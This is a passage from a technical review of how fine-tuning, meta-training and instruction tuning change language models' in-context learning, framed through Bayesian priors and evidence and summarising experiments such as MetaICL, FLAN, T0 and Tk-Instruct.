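Fine-tuning could add tasks to the set a model assigns probability to, or remove them. It could keep the same tasks and shift probability between them, or change how strongly each demonstration counts as evidence.

Suppose a prompt reverses the labels, marking favourable reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". The model assigns probability to two tasks, the usual one and the reversed one, with a 10% chance that any label is wrong under either. A reversed label then has probability 0.9 under the reversed task and 0.1 under the usual one, so each demonstration favours the reversed task 9 to 1.

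The calculation is easiest in odds. A prior of 0.1 for the reversed task means odds of 1 to 9. Each demonstration multiplies the odds by nine, so the first makes them even and the second makes them 9 to 1 in favour of the reversed task. If fine-tuning on ordinary labels has cut the prior to 0.001, the odds start at 1 to 999. Three demonstrations bring them to 729 to 999, still slightly below even, and a fourth brings them to 6,561 to 999. If fine-tuning has removed the reversed task altogether, its prior is zero, and its probability stays at zero however many demonstrations the model sees.

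Finally, suppose that the prior is still 0.1 but each demonstration favors the reversed task by only 1.5 to 1. The odds start at 9 to 1 against the reversed task. Five demonstrations multiply the odds in its favor by 7.6 and six multiply them by 11.4, so the model needs six to overcome the prior.

| Demonstrations | Prior 0.1, evidence 9 to 1 | Prior 0.001, evidence 9 to 1 | Prior 0, evidence 9 to 1 | Prior 0.1, evidence 1.5 to 1 |
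|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 6 | over 0.999 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.56 |

The entries are probabilities of the reversed task, and the formula turns them into predictions. After two demonstrations, the model with a prior of 0.1 and strong evidence gives a new review the reversed label with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82.

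Evidence can weaken for two reasons. The model may represent the reversed task less precisely, so that it gives reversed labels a probability of only 0.6 under that task and 0.4 under the usual one. Or it may represent the task as precisely as before but give each demonstration less weight, as if it were a fraction of one. Either can reduce the evidence from each demonstration to 1.5 to 1. As the prompt gets longer, the probability of a reversed label approaches 0.9 if the model is discounting demonstrations, but never exceeds 0.6 if its representation of the task is imprecise.

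A missing task is hard to distinguish from a very unlikely one. If a task has a prior probability of one in a billion and each demonstration favours it over the usual task by 9 to 1, the model would still favour the usual task after nine demonstrations and would switch at the tenth. An experimenter who stopped at eight might wrongly conclude that the task was missing.

A trained network may not have a fixed list of tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers that the network had to infer from up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like a Bayesian learner that assumed only those tasks existed, and it did badly on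 new ones. With more tasks it began to depart from this, and past a threshold between roughly 16,000 and 33,000 tasks it came close to the best possible method for all tasks of this kind, including tasks it had not been trained on.

More training made the network better at new tasks when the number of training tasks was above the threshold, but fit it more closely to the training tasks when the number was below. These networks learned regression from scratch, so the thresholds don't apply to fine-tuning a language model. But the result gives a reason to expect that fine-tuning on narrow and wide ranges of tasks could change in-context learning in opposite directions.

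### A better start and faster learning

When every demonstration counts equally, the example reduces to a straight line:

log odds after k demonstrations = log prior odds + k × log evidence ratio

The prior sets where the line starts, and the evidence ratio sets how steeply it rises. A score at a single k depends on both. In the table, the model with weak evidence is ahead of the model with the 0.001 prior after two demonstrations but far behind it after four. Testing only 2-shot prompts would therefore make the slower learner look better. Bateson's 1942 curve of deutero-learning has the same weakness, since it plots the score after a fixed number of trials, and a subject can score higher by learning faster or by starting each experiment with better guesses.

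Subtracting the zero-shot score doesn't solve the problem. Between zero and two demonstrations, the reversed task's probability rises by 0.80 when its prior is 0.1 but by only about 0.07 when its prior is 0.001, although each demonstration multiplies the odds by nine in both cases. Researchers therefore need the whole learning curve, in probabilities as well as accuracy. If a model always outputs its most likely label, its accuracy may not change until the odds cross one.

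Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted such curves in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, with separate terms for the task prior, the model's knowledge of each task, and a coefficient K that multiplies the number of demonstrations. If K is one half, two demonstrations count as one. On small models trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial text, the fitted K generally rose with the length of the demonstrations, as expected if K measures the evidence in each demonstration.

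They then fine-tuned these models on text from one of five hidden processes. A little fine-tuning strongly changed the prior but not the knowledge of each task, and larger models needed more training to shift their prior. Preference tuning also reduced the models' knowledge, even of the favoured process. They found that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, started with a lower prior than the base version on behaviours that its developers had discouraged. Enough demonstrations still brought those behaviours back. This matches the example, where lowering the prior from 0.1 to 0.001 means the model needs more demonstrations but can still reach the behaviour.

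The prior can also be changed without training, by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gave the tuned Llama model up to 128 demonstrations of how a particular personality would answer yes-or-no questions. As demonstrations were added, the probability of a matching answer rose slowly, then sharply, then levelled off. Adding the vector made the sharp rise come after fewer or more demonstrations. A mathematical model that treated the vector as a change to the prior and the demonstrations as evidence predicted the results on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

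Their curves also show that later demonstrations added less than earlier ones, so a straight line is too simple. If evidence grew with the square root of k, for instance, four demonstrations would count as two, and the model with the 0.001 prior would need ten demonstrations instead of four to switch tasks.

### Where models depart from Bayes' rule

A Bayesian who treats the demonstrations as independent examples of one task should reach the same conclusion regardless of their order, but language models often don't. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models estimated whether a defendant was guilty, and their probability of convicting fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Instructing the models to follow Bayes' rule did not remove such deviations.

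Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether a model's predictions change as it generates its own data. In the coin test, a model sees 50 coin flips and then generates more. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian model's predictions should stay the same on average. For most of the models tested, they did over 25 generated flips, but they drifted more often over 100. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on this test than the largest GPT-3 model, and Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason. When the data were numbers from a bell curve instead of coin flips, nearly all the models failed even over short continuations. The paper concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

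Other coin experiments have had less negative results. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models started from badly calibrated priors but mostly updated them correctly. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), larger and more capable base models update more coherently. In *BayesBench* (2026), however, larger models often became far too confident as flips accumulated, while smaller ones stayed too close to fifty-fifty.

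There is some direct evidence that post-training changes how models weigh observations. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) gave models 100 rolls of a die whose most common face changed halfway through, and a similar task with continuous numbers. The models behaved as if older observations counted for less, and the instruction-tuned versions discounted them more strongly than the base versions. If each observation kept 90% of its weight at every step, one from ten steps earlier would count about a third as much as a new one. Discounting older observations is sensible when the die can change, but it would waste evidence in a prompt where all the demonstrations come from one task.

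Training can also aim to improve how a model updates on new evidence. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two fine-tuned copies of a model that recommends flights to a user with unknown preferences and sees the user's choice after each of five rounds. One copy was trained on the user's true choices, and the other on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong. On new users, the copy trained on true choices agreed with the ideal assistant 69% of the time, and the copy trained on the assistant's recommendations 84%. Random guessing would give 33%. Training on the ideal assistant's recommendations therefore taught the model more about updating than training on correct answers, which are the usual targets in instruction tuning.

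The copy trained on true choices also had a problem that none of the three changes describes. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated its beliefs about the user from its internal activations and found that it had gathered more information than it used in its recommendations.

Post-training that teaches a model to reason in writing before it answers could make its final answers more Bayesian without changing how it infers a task from demonstrations when it answers directly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a puzzle about eight invented classes of protein, with every probability that Bayes' rule requires stated in the prompt. Without written reasoning, the models were far from the correct answer. With it, modern models came close to the exact solution, and in a harder version Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded by writing and running a simulation. These models applied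 Bayes' rule as an explicit calculation, whereas Xie and colleagues' account concerns next-token prediction.

On artificial text, Arora and colleagues' Bayesian formula was the best at predicting the rest of a learning curve from its first 5%. But on seven real models, formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. A fitted prior therefore summarizes a learning curve, and a good fit does not show that the network stores a list of tasks with a probability for each.

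## Meta-training on demonstrations

Meta-training is the most direct attempt to improve in-context learning by fine-tuning, since every training item is a few-shot prompt. By Baxter's standard, it succeeds only if the model improves on tasks outside the training mixture, and most experiments since 2021 have found this improvement. But a model can also score higher because it makes a better guess before seeing the demonstrations, and this seems to explain a good part of the gain.

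### How MetaICL works

Min and colleagues started from GPT-2 Large, a base model with 770 million weights, and a collection of public datasets, each of which counts as one task. A training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a task at random, such as labelling film reviews.
2. Draw k + 1 examples of it. With k = 16, this gives 17 labelled reviews.
3. Join the examples into one text and hold back the last label.
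4. Compute −log P(yₖ₊₁ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁), the loss on that label given everything before it, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The full run of 30,000 steps took four and a half hours on eight graphics processors. The prompts contain no instructions, only inputs and each dataset's original label words, so the model has to work out the task from the examples. Words like "positive" and "negative" can still help it a lot, which is why a later method, symbol tuning, replaces them with arbitrary labels. At test time, the model reads 16 demonstrations of an unfamiliar task and a new input, and the experimenters take the permitted answer with the highest probability.

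They also tried a "channel" variant, which predicts the input from the label. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) · P(y), and the variant sets P(y) equal for all labels. Each demonstration puts the label before the review, and the model is trained to predict the text of the last review from its label. To classify a new review, the model computes how probable its text would be after "negative" and after "positive". If the log-probabilities were −50 and −52, the text would be e², or 7.4, times as probable after "negative", which gives that label a probability of 88%. A model that gives the word "positive" too high a probability regardless of the review will make mistakes with the plain method. This bias matters less with the channel method, because it treats all labels as equally likely in advance.

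### Results on unfamiliar tasks

The collection has 142 datasets, covering classification, question answering, paraphrase detection and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Min and colleagues divided them into training and test groups in seven ways, with no dataset in both groups, and tested on 52 tasks in all. One split trains on tasks with at least 10,000 examples and tests on tasks with fewer. Two use the same format for training and testing, and four test a format or skill absent from training.

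The two main comparisons are with an untuned model, which is given the same demonstrations but has had no meta-training, and a multitask model, which is trained on the same tasks but given no demonstrations in training or testing. Scores are out of 100 and are averages of accuracy or F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

| Training tasks → test tasks | Multitask | Untuned | MetaICL | Untuned, channel | MetaICL, channel |
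|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many examples → few examples | 35.6 | 38.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 49.1 |
| Classification → classification | 37.3 | 37.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 50.7 |
| Other → classification | 36.8 | 37.4 | 38.1 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Questions → questions | 45.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 40.8 | 44.9 |
| Other → questions | 36.0 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| Other → inference | 40.7 | 34.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 54.6 |
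| Other → paraphrase | 30.6 | 33.7 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 52.2 |

The evidence for meta-training is strongest in the last two columns, which both use the channel method. Meta-training improved the score there in all seven splits, by between 1.1 and 14.7 points. In the first split, it reached 49.1, slightly above the 48.6 that GPT-J reached with the same method, untuned but about eight times as large. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on each test task's 16 examples gave 46.4, while meta-training followed by such fine-tuning gave 52.0.

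Plain MetaICL is much less reliable. It beat the untuned model by five points in the first split but fell slightly below it in two others. In four of the seven splits, it scored lower than the untuned channel model, so reversing the direction of prediction, which requires no training, helped more than meta-training did. The paper's statement that MetaICL consistently outperforms its baselines therefore holds only for the channel version, which was still not the best in question answering.

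When the training and test tasks were both question answering, plain MetaICL beat multitask training by only 0.3 points. The multitask model could already answer such questions, so the demonstrations added little. The paraphrase result shows a different failure, in which the model seems to have stopped responding to the demonstrations. It scored 33.1 both on average over five sets of demonstrations and with the worst set. A model that gives every pair the same answer would score about 33 if the two answers were equally common.

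### How much the demonstrations contribute

When Min and colleagues varied the number of examples in the prompt (k) from 0 to 32, scores generally rose and then levelled off near k = 16. They attribute the plateau to the model's 1,024-token limit, which leaves little room for more examples. Most of their results are for k = 16 only, so they cannot be used to distinguish better performance without examples from faster learning as examples are added.

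Written instructions were available for 44 tasks. Adding them raised plain MetaICL's score from 40.4 to 43.2, and raised the untuned model's score, with the same demonstrations, from 34.5 to 45.2. The untuned model thus went from about six points behind plain MetaICL to two points ahead, which suggests that plain meta-training had mostly helped the model recognise what it was supposed to do. Channel MetaICL with instructions scored highest, at 46.9.

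Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, developed nearly the same method at the same time, but put an instruction at the start of every training item. One of their two test beds, BinaryClfs, contains 204 yes-or-no classification tasks. Its score is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 50. With five demonstrations, GPT-2 Large scored 58.3 untuned and 69.8 after in-context tuning, a gain of 11.5 points. An instruction-tuned version, which had no demonstrations in training or testing, scored 66.3, 8 points above the untuned model.

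The other test bed, LAMA, gives clearer evidence of better learning. Each task is a factual relation, such as a person's place of birth, and the model must pick the right word from 21,000. Without an instruction, only the demonstrations show which relation is meant. One demonstration raised the accuracy of an untuned BERT-Large, an older language model, from 1.4% to 3.5%. After tuning, one demonstration raised it from 9.3% to 19.4%. With five demonstrations, the untuned model reached 12.5% and the tuned one 22.9%, so most of the tuned model's gain came from the first demonstration. Chen and colleagues removed common answers from the data so that a model could not score well by copying words from the prompt.

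Tuning also made the models less sensitive to the order of the demonstrations. The variance due to order fell by 68% on LAMA and 83% on BinaryClfs, which brings the models closer to a Bayesian learner, whose predictions don't depend on order. The models scored higher with demonstrations than without, so they did not become less sensitive by ignoring them.

A model's learning can also improve without fine-tuning. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) gave models a series of tasks in the prompt. On simple regression problems and a game of choosing between two options with uncertain rewards, earlier tasks changed both the model's expectations about later ones and its strategy for learning them. The effect resembles the improvement of Hull's subjects from one list of syllables to the next, but unlike the effect of meta-training, it lasts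 only as long as the prompt.

### The variety of training tasks

Min and colleagues reran their first split with 7, 15 and 30 of its 61 training tasks, using ten random selections of each size. More tasks helped on average, but results varied a lot between selections. They then compared a varied set of 13 tasks, including question answering, inference, relation extraction and sentiment, with a narrow set of 13 that contained only sentiment, topic and hate-speech classification. Plain MetaICL scored 45.6 with the varied set but only 38.8 with the narrow one, barely above the untuned model's 38.2.

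Training on the 13 varied tasks scored higher than training on the full set of 61, which scored 43.3. With the channel method, the full set scored higher, 49.1 to 47.2, so fewer tasks are not always better. But the first result does show that the number of tasks is a poor measure of their variety.

In regression, researchers can calculate exactly what a network ought to do with a given set of tasks. Each task in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues is a hidden list of numbers w. An example consists of a list x and an answer y, which equals w · x plus some noise. A learner that assumes only the training tasks exist should estimate w as a weighted average of the training lists, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²). Here S is the list's total squared error on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This works very well on the training tasks, but the estimate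 can never leave the region that those lists span. The alternative is ridge regression, which calculates

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

directly from the examples, where X holds the inputs, y now holds all their answers and I is the identity matrix. It is the best method when w can be any list drawn from a bell curve, and it makes no use of the training tasks.

Below the task threshold, a network first moved towards ridge regression during training, then away from it as it fitted the training tasks more closely. Stopping early would have left it better at new tasks. In a smaller network, the training time before this turning point grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Above the threshold, the network kept getting closer to ridge regression for as long as training ran.

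A network above the threshold learned the general method, even though memorising the training tasks would have given it a slightly lower training loss. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, and making the small network wider or deeper raised it, which fits the idea that a network generalises when memorising is hard. The threshold only about doubled each time the length of the hidden list doubled, from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length, so the training tasks did not need to cover the whole space.

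It is hard to say which side of such a threshold MetaICL is on, because nobody has a good way to count the tasks in GPT-2's pretraining text. Min and colleagues tried training for longer and found no benefit.

### When the task changes within a prompt

Every MetaICL prompt contains a single task, so a model trained this way never has to abandon a conclusion that was right earlier in the prompt. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model does have to. They trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions, with one function per prompt. At test time, a prompt began with up to 20 examples of a linear function and then switched without warning to a quadratic one.

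The more linear examples there were, the larger the error on the quadratic function that followed. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each one helped less than the last. A learner that fits all the examples in a prompt to a single function should behave roughly like this, and in training the function had never changed within a prompt.

The order of training affected how quickly the networks recovered from the switch to a quadratic function. One network trained on linear functions for the first half of training and quadratic ones for the second. Another started with linear functions and then trained on a mixture, and a third trained on both at random throughout. The first recovered fastest and the third slowest. When the switch came after many linear examples, the third hardly improved at all.

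Training on one kind of task after another does not necessarily make a network more flexible. The first network did much worse when the test prompt switched from quadratic to linear functions than when it switched from linear to quadratic. The other two did about equally well in both directions. Rød and colleagues attribute the difference to forgetting, because the first network had not trained on linear functions since the halfway point. Its quick recovery in the first test probably came from a strong bias toward quadratic functions, which happened to suit that test. The networks were tiny and the functions had only two inputs, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language models.

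### Learning from an ideal learner's guesses

Meta-training normally scores a model against the correct answer, even when the prompt doesn't contain enough information to find it. The flight-recommendation models that Tsvilodub and colleagues examined come from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), which used a different target. The experiment used 624 simulated users, each with fixed preferences about price, duration, number of stops and departure time. Each user is in effect a task, and each flight the user chooses is a demonstration.

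Existing models learned little from these choices. GPT-4.1 Mini picked the user's favourite of three flights 40% of the time after one round and 42% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45% to 51%, while an ideal Bayesian assistant improved from 58% to 81%. Models without instruction tuning did not improve meaningfully over the rounds either, so post-training probably did not cause the weak learning.

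Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of each of three open models, one on the users' true choices and one on the Bayesian assistant's guesses. The table gives accuracy after one round and after five:

| Model | Untuned | Trained on true choices | Trained on the assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
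| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Both kinds of training made the models learn from later rounds, but training on the assistant's guesses worked better for all three models. Qiu and colleagues think that imitating the assistant teaches a model to stay uncertain. Noise in the targets may also matter. After one round, several flights may be reasonable guesses, and which one the user prefers depends on facts that are not in the prompt. The assistant's guess depends only on the prompt, so a model can learn the assistant's rule from fewer examples. With unlimited data, training on the true choices should in principle lead to the same predictions, because a model minimises its loss by matching the real probabilities.

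The skill carried over to other products. On hotels, which were not part of the training, the untuned Gemma model scored 37%, the version trained on true choices 53% and the version trained on the assistant's guesses 66%. On a shopping task with descriptions of real products, the three scored 54%, 61% and 73%. These tasks all involve inferring someone's preferences from their choices, so they don't show that the model would also get better at other kinds of inference, such as inferring a labeller's rule for film reviews.

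Qiu and colleagues also had 500 people choose flights. The untuned models predicted these choices fairly well from the start but did not improve. Most people prefer cheaper flights, so a sensible prior was enough for a good score. The fine-tuned models did improve from round to round, a difference that first-round scores alone would not show.

There is some evidence that the training created a new representation of the ideal assistant's beliefs inside the model. Tsvilodub and colleagues found almost no sign of these beliefs in the untuned Gemma model's activations. They could read them from the middle layers of both fine-tuned versions, more accurately in the one trained on the assistant's guesses. Copying the beliefs from that version into the one trained on true choices improved the latter's recommendations, but not to the level of the former's. The training therefore seems to have improved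 both the beliefs and the way the model acts on them.

### Longer prompts and repeated attempts

MetaICL's limit of a few dozen demonstrations came mostly from the short prompts of its time. He, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Fine-tune Once*, extended the method to models with around seven billion weights and prompts of about 20 to 1,500 demonstrations. At this length, MetaICL's objective becomes wasteful, because the model reads a prompt of thousands of tokens and gets feedback on one answer. They therefore scored every answer in the prompt:

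loss = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x₀, y₀, …, xⱼ₋₁, yⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

The first term trains the model to answer with no demonstrations, the second with one, and so on. The sum is the area under the curve of loss against number of demonstrations, so training can reduce it either by lowering the loss with no demonstrations or by making the loss fall faster as demonstrations are added.

On tasks outside the training set, this method beat few-shot meta-training by between 1.3 points (classification) and 4.2 points (assigning several labels at once), and came close to fine-tuning a separate model for each task. He and colleagues also found that it preserved more of the base model's ability to use long prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning examples are much shorter than the prompts a model can handle, so training on them can weaken this ability and damage in-context learning, even when their content is harmless.

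Other recent methods change the training objective. *More is not always better* (2025) covers 50 tasks with 1 to 350 demonstrations and adjusts the weight of each demonstration during training to limit the harm from noisy ones. Spectrum Tuning, by Sorensen and colleagues, uses meta-training to recover flexibility that post-training reduced.

A model can also learn from its own failed attempts if they stay in the prompt. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't train this skill, because it treats every attempt as independent. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model with four billion weights up to three attempts at the same problem. After each failure, the model wrote a short reflection that it could read on the next attempt. Each action in the first attempt was credited with that attempt's reward, plus 0.6 times the second attempt's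 reward and 0.36 times the third's. Using the first attempt to gather information could therefore increase the total credit.

The table compares this with the best standard method, trained on the same number of attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Environment | Training | Solved by 1st attempt | By 2nd | By 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Standard | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
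| Sokoban | Across attempts | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | Standard | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | Across attempts | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | Standard | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | Across attempts | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the new training made the first attempt worse and the later ones much better, so a better starting guess cannot explain the improvement. Greater variety might explain some of it. Standard training had narrowed the range of things the model tried, and a model that tries different things each time is more likely to succeed eventually. What the model carried over from earlier attempts also mattered. In Sokoban, success by the third attempt was 34.8% when the prompt kept only a record of the earlier moves and 56.4% when it kept only the reflections.

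The benefit extended to some new tasks. After training on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulation, the model succeeded at cooling an object and putting it away in 81.0% of cases, compared with 58.1% after standard training. For moving two objects, the success rates were 50.2% and 36.0%. The main drawback is that training took about twice as long, because each attempt has to wait for the one before it.

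## Instruction tuning on many tasks

Instruction tuning usually uses written requests instead of the demonstrations used in meta-training. It clearly achieves its aim of enabling a model to do a task without examples. Whether it also helps the model learn more from demonstrations depends largely on whether the tuning data included any.

### Turning a dataset into instructions

Developers turn a labelled dataset into instructions using templates, which are requests with gaps for the data. For film reviews, one template might ask whether a review is positive or negative, and another might ask whether the reviewer would recommend the film. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets and fine-tuned a Google model on the resulting instructions to produce FLAN. Up to three of the ten templates for each dataset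 reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a negative review.

Instruction tuning computes the loss only on the answers, and it is short compared with pretraining. *OPT-IML*, a Meta project by Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), used about 2 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the number used to pretrain the base model.

The templates matter as well as the data. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on inputs and answers alone, or with only the dataset's name before each input, the models did substantially worse on unfamiliar tasks. Training on many tasks therefore does not explain the gain by itself.

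### What counts as a new task

A new set of film reviews is a weak test for a model that has already trained on three others. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into 12 clusters by task type. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate model without any datasets from that cluster. When testing natural language inference, they also left out paraphrase detection, a similar task. Iyer and colleagues measured performance separately on new types of task, new datasets of a familiar type, and new examples from familiar datasets. They also searched for long runs of words shared by training and test tasks, and checked about 14,000 suspicious pairs of tasks by hand.

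By Baxter's standard, testing a model on new examples from datasets it was trained on does not measure learning to learn. Even the strictest of these splits draws its training and test tasks from one environment, since language researchers built nearly all of the datasets and most of the answers are short.

### From 62 datasets to nearly 2,000 tasks

FLAN has 137 billion weights. With the best template for each dataset, it beat GPT-3's zero-shot score on 20 of 25 datasets and GPT-3's few-shot score on 10. On 15 datasets that Iyer and colleagues compiled, FLAN's zero-shot average was 62.3, compared with 52.5 for the base model.

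A month later, a large open collaboration released T0, a model with 11 billion weights. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, left four types of task out of T0's training. T0 matched or beat GPT-3's zero-shot results on 9 of 11 datasets of those types, although GPT-3 is 16 times as large.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. Each comes with a full definition, averaging 57 words, and examples of right and wrong answers. Their model, Tk-Instruct, reads the definition and two demonstrations, so its training combines instruction tuning with meta-training. They scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures how far a response shares words with a reference answer in the same order. On 119 unfamiliar English tasks, with the same definition and demonstrations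 for every model, the results were:

| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a demonstration | 28.5 |
| T5, 11 billion weights, untuned | 30.2 |
| T0, 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 fine-tuned on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

InstructGPT is the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained on customers' prompts. T0 barely outperformed its untuned base, T5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions in T0's training data were too different in style from their own. If so, T0 had learned to follow only one kind of instruction.

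Google then scaled the method up with Flan-PaLM. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, reports that Google tuned base models of up to 540 billion weights on 1,836 tasks, with worked reasoning in some answers, and that this improved on the base models by 9.4% on average. In few-shot tests reported by Iyer and colleagues, tuning raised the largest version's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 71.3% to 73.5%. It raised the same model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, from 49.1% to 57.9%. The demonstrations in these tests had ordinary labels, so the scores do not show how Flan-PaLM would respond to flipped labels.

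Two projects then tested which parts of the recipe mattered. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) published the Flan-PaLM data and tested its ingredients on T5 models, mostly the one with 3 billion weights. Iyer and colleagues merged eight collections into one of 1,991 tasks and used it to tune OPT, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, producing OPT-IML. Their largest model, with 175 billion weights, scored 47.1% on few-shot MMLU, while Longpre and colleagues' 3-billion-weight model scored 52.4%. About 94% of the OPT-IML tasks were also in the Flan Collection, so the choice of tasks can hardly explain the difference. But the base models differed a lot, with T5 trained on a trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion.

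### More tasks, larger models and more phrasings

Training on more tasks improves performance on unfamiliar ones, with diminishing returns. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tasks doubled, up to all 757 English training tasks. Adding examples of each task stopped helping at about 64 per task. Longpre and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU as they increased the number of tasks to 1,836, for all but their smallest model. Scores on tasks in the training data peaked at about 200 tasks and then declined, as one would expect if a more general skill competes with specialised ones for the same weights.

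Task variety had a less consistent effect on few-shot performance. When Iyer and colleagues increased the number of task categories from 4 to 93, zero-shot scores on unfamiliar tasks rose, but five-shot scores tended to fall.

The early papers reported different results on whether smaller models benefit from instruction tuning. Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion weights. Only the two largest improved on unfamiliar tasks, and the others got worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity. But T0 improved with 11 billion weights, as did a version with 3 billion, after training on a similar number of datasets, so capacity alone can't explain the difference.

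Sanh and colleagues point to two differences. T5 was originally pretrained to fill in missing text, which often prepares a model better for fine-tuning than predicting the next token does, and their prompts were more varied. The first difference is not essential, because instruction tuning also helped OPT, an ordinary next-token model. Tuning raised the zero-shot MMLU score of OPT's 1.3-billion-parameter version from 23.5%, about chance, to 34.9%, although the tuned model did slightly worse than its base on BIG-Bench Hard. The threshold that Wei and colleagues found seems specific to their models and data, rather than a general property of instruction tuning.

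The two groups also got different results when they varied the wording of prompts. Wei and colleagues saw a negligible benefit from extra templates. Sanh and colleagues compared versions of T0 trained with one prompt per dataset and with an average of 5.7. The larger number raised the median score on 8 of 11 datasets and narrowed the spread of scores across differently worded test prompts on 7. Adding prompts that reversed the task helped further. T0's contributors wrote more inventive prompts than FLAN's, including one in which an administrator of a question-and-answer website wants to know whether to merge two posts. A model probably learns more from seeing a request in different situations than from seeing the same number of rewordings.

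This robustness is a large part of what instruction tuning offers. Sanh and colleagues tried ten phrasings of one inference task on GPT-3, and nine gave results close to guessing. A base model may be able to do a task and still fail because of how the prompt is worded.

### Training on one kind of prompt and testing on another

A model could learn to follow instructions and become better at using demonstrations along the way, or the two skills could be separate. Wang and colleagues tested this directly by training copies of a 3-billion-weight T5 model on the same tasks with different prompts. The table gives ROUGE-L on unfamiliar tasks:

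| Training prompts | Tested with definition only | Tested with two demonstrations only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset name and task type | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Definition | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two demonstrations | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and two demonstrations | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

Adding two demonstrations to the definition raised the score by only 1.4 points for the model trained on definitions, compared with 12.2 points for the model trained on definitions and demonstrations. The tasks were identical, so the difference comes from what the models' training prompts contained.

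Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to use definitions does not generalise to using demonstrations, or the reverse. The first claim is slightly too strong, because training on definitions instead of bare dataset names raised the score with demonstrations from 23.0 to 36.4. The second is right, because the model trained on demonstrations was worse at using a definition than the one trained on names.

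Longpre and colleagues mixed both kinds of prompt and found that each helped the other. As little as 5% of few-shot prompts in the training data clearly improved zero-shot scores, and 10% of zero-shot prompts improved few-shot scores. The best proportion of few-shot prompts lay anywhere between 10% and 90%. They also removed the few-shot prompts from the full recipe:

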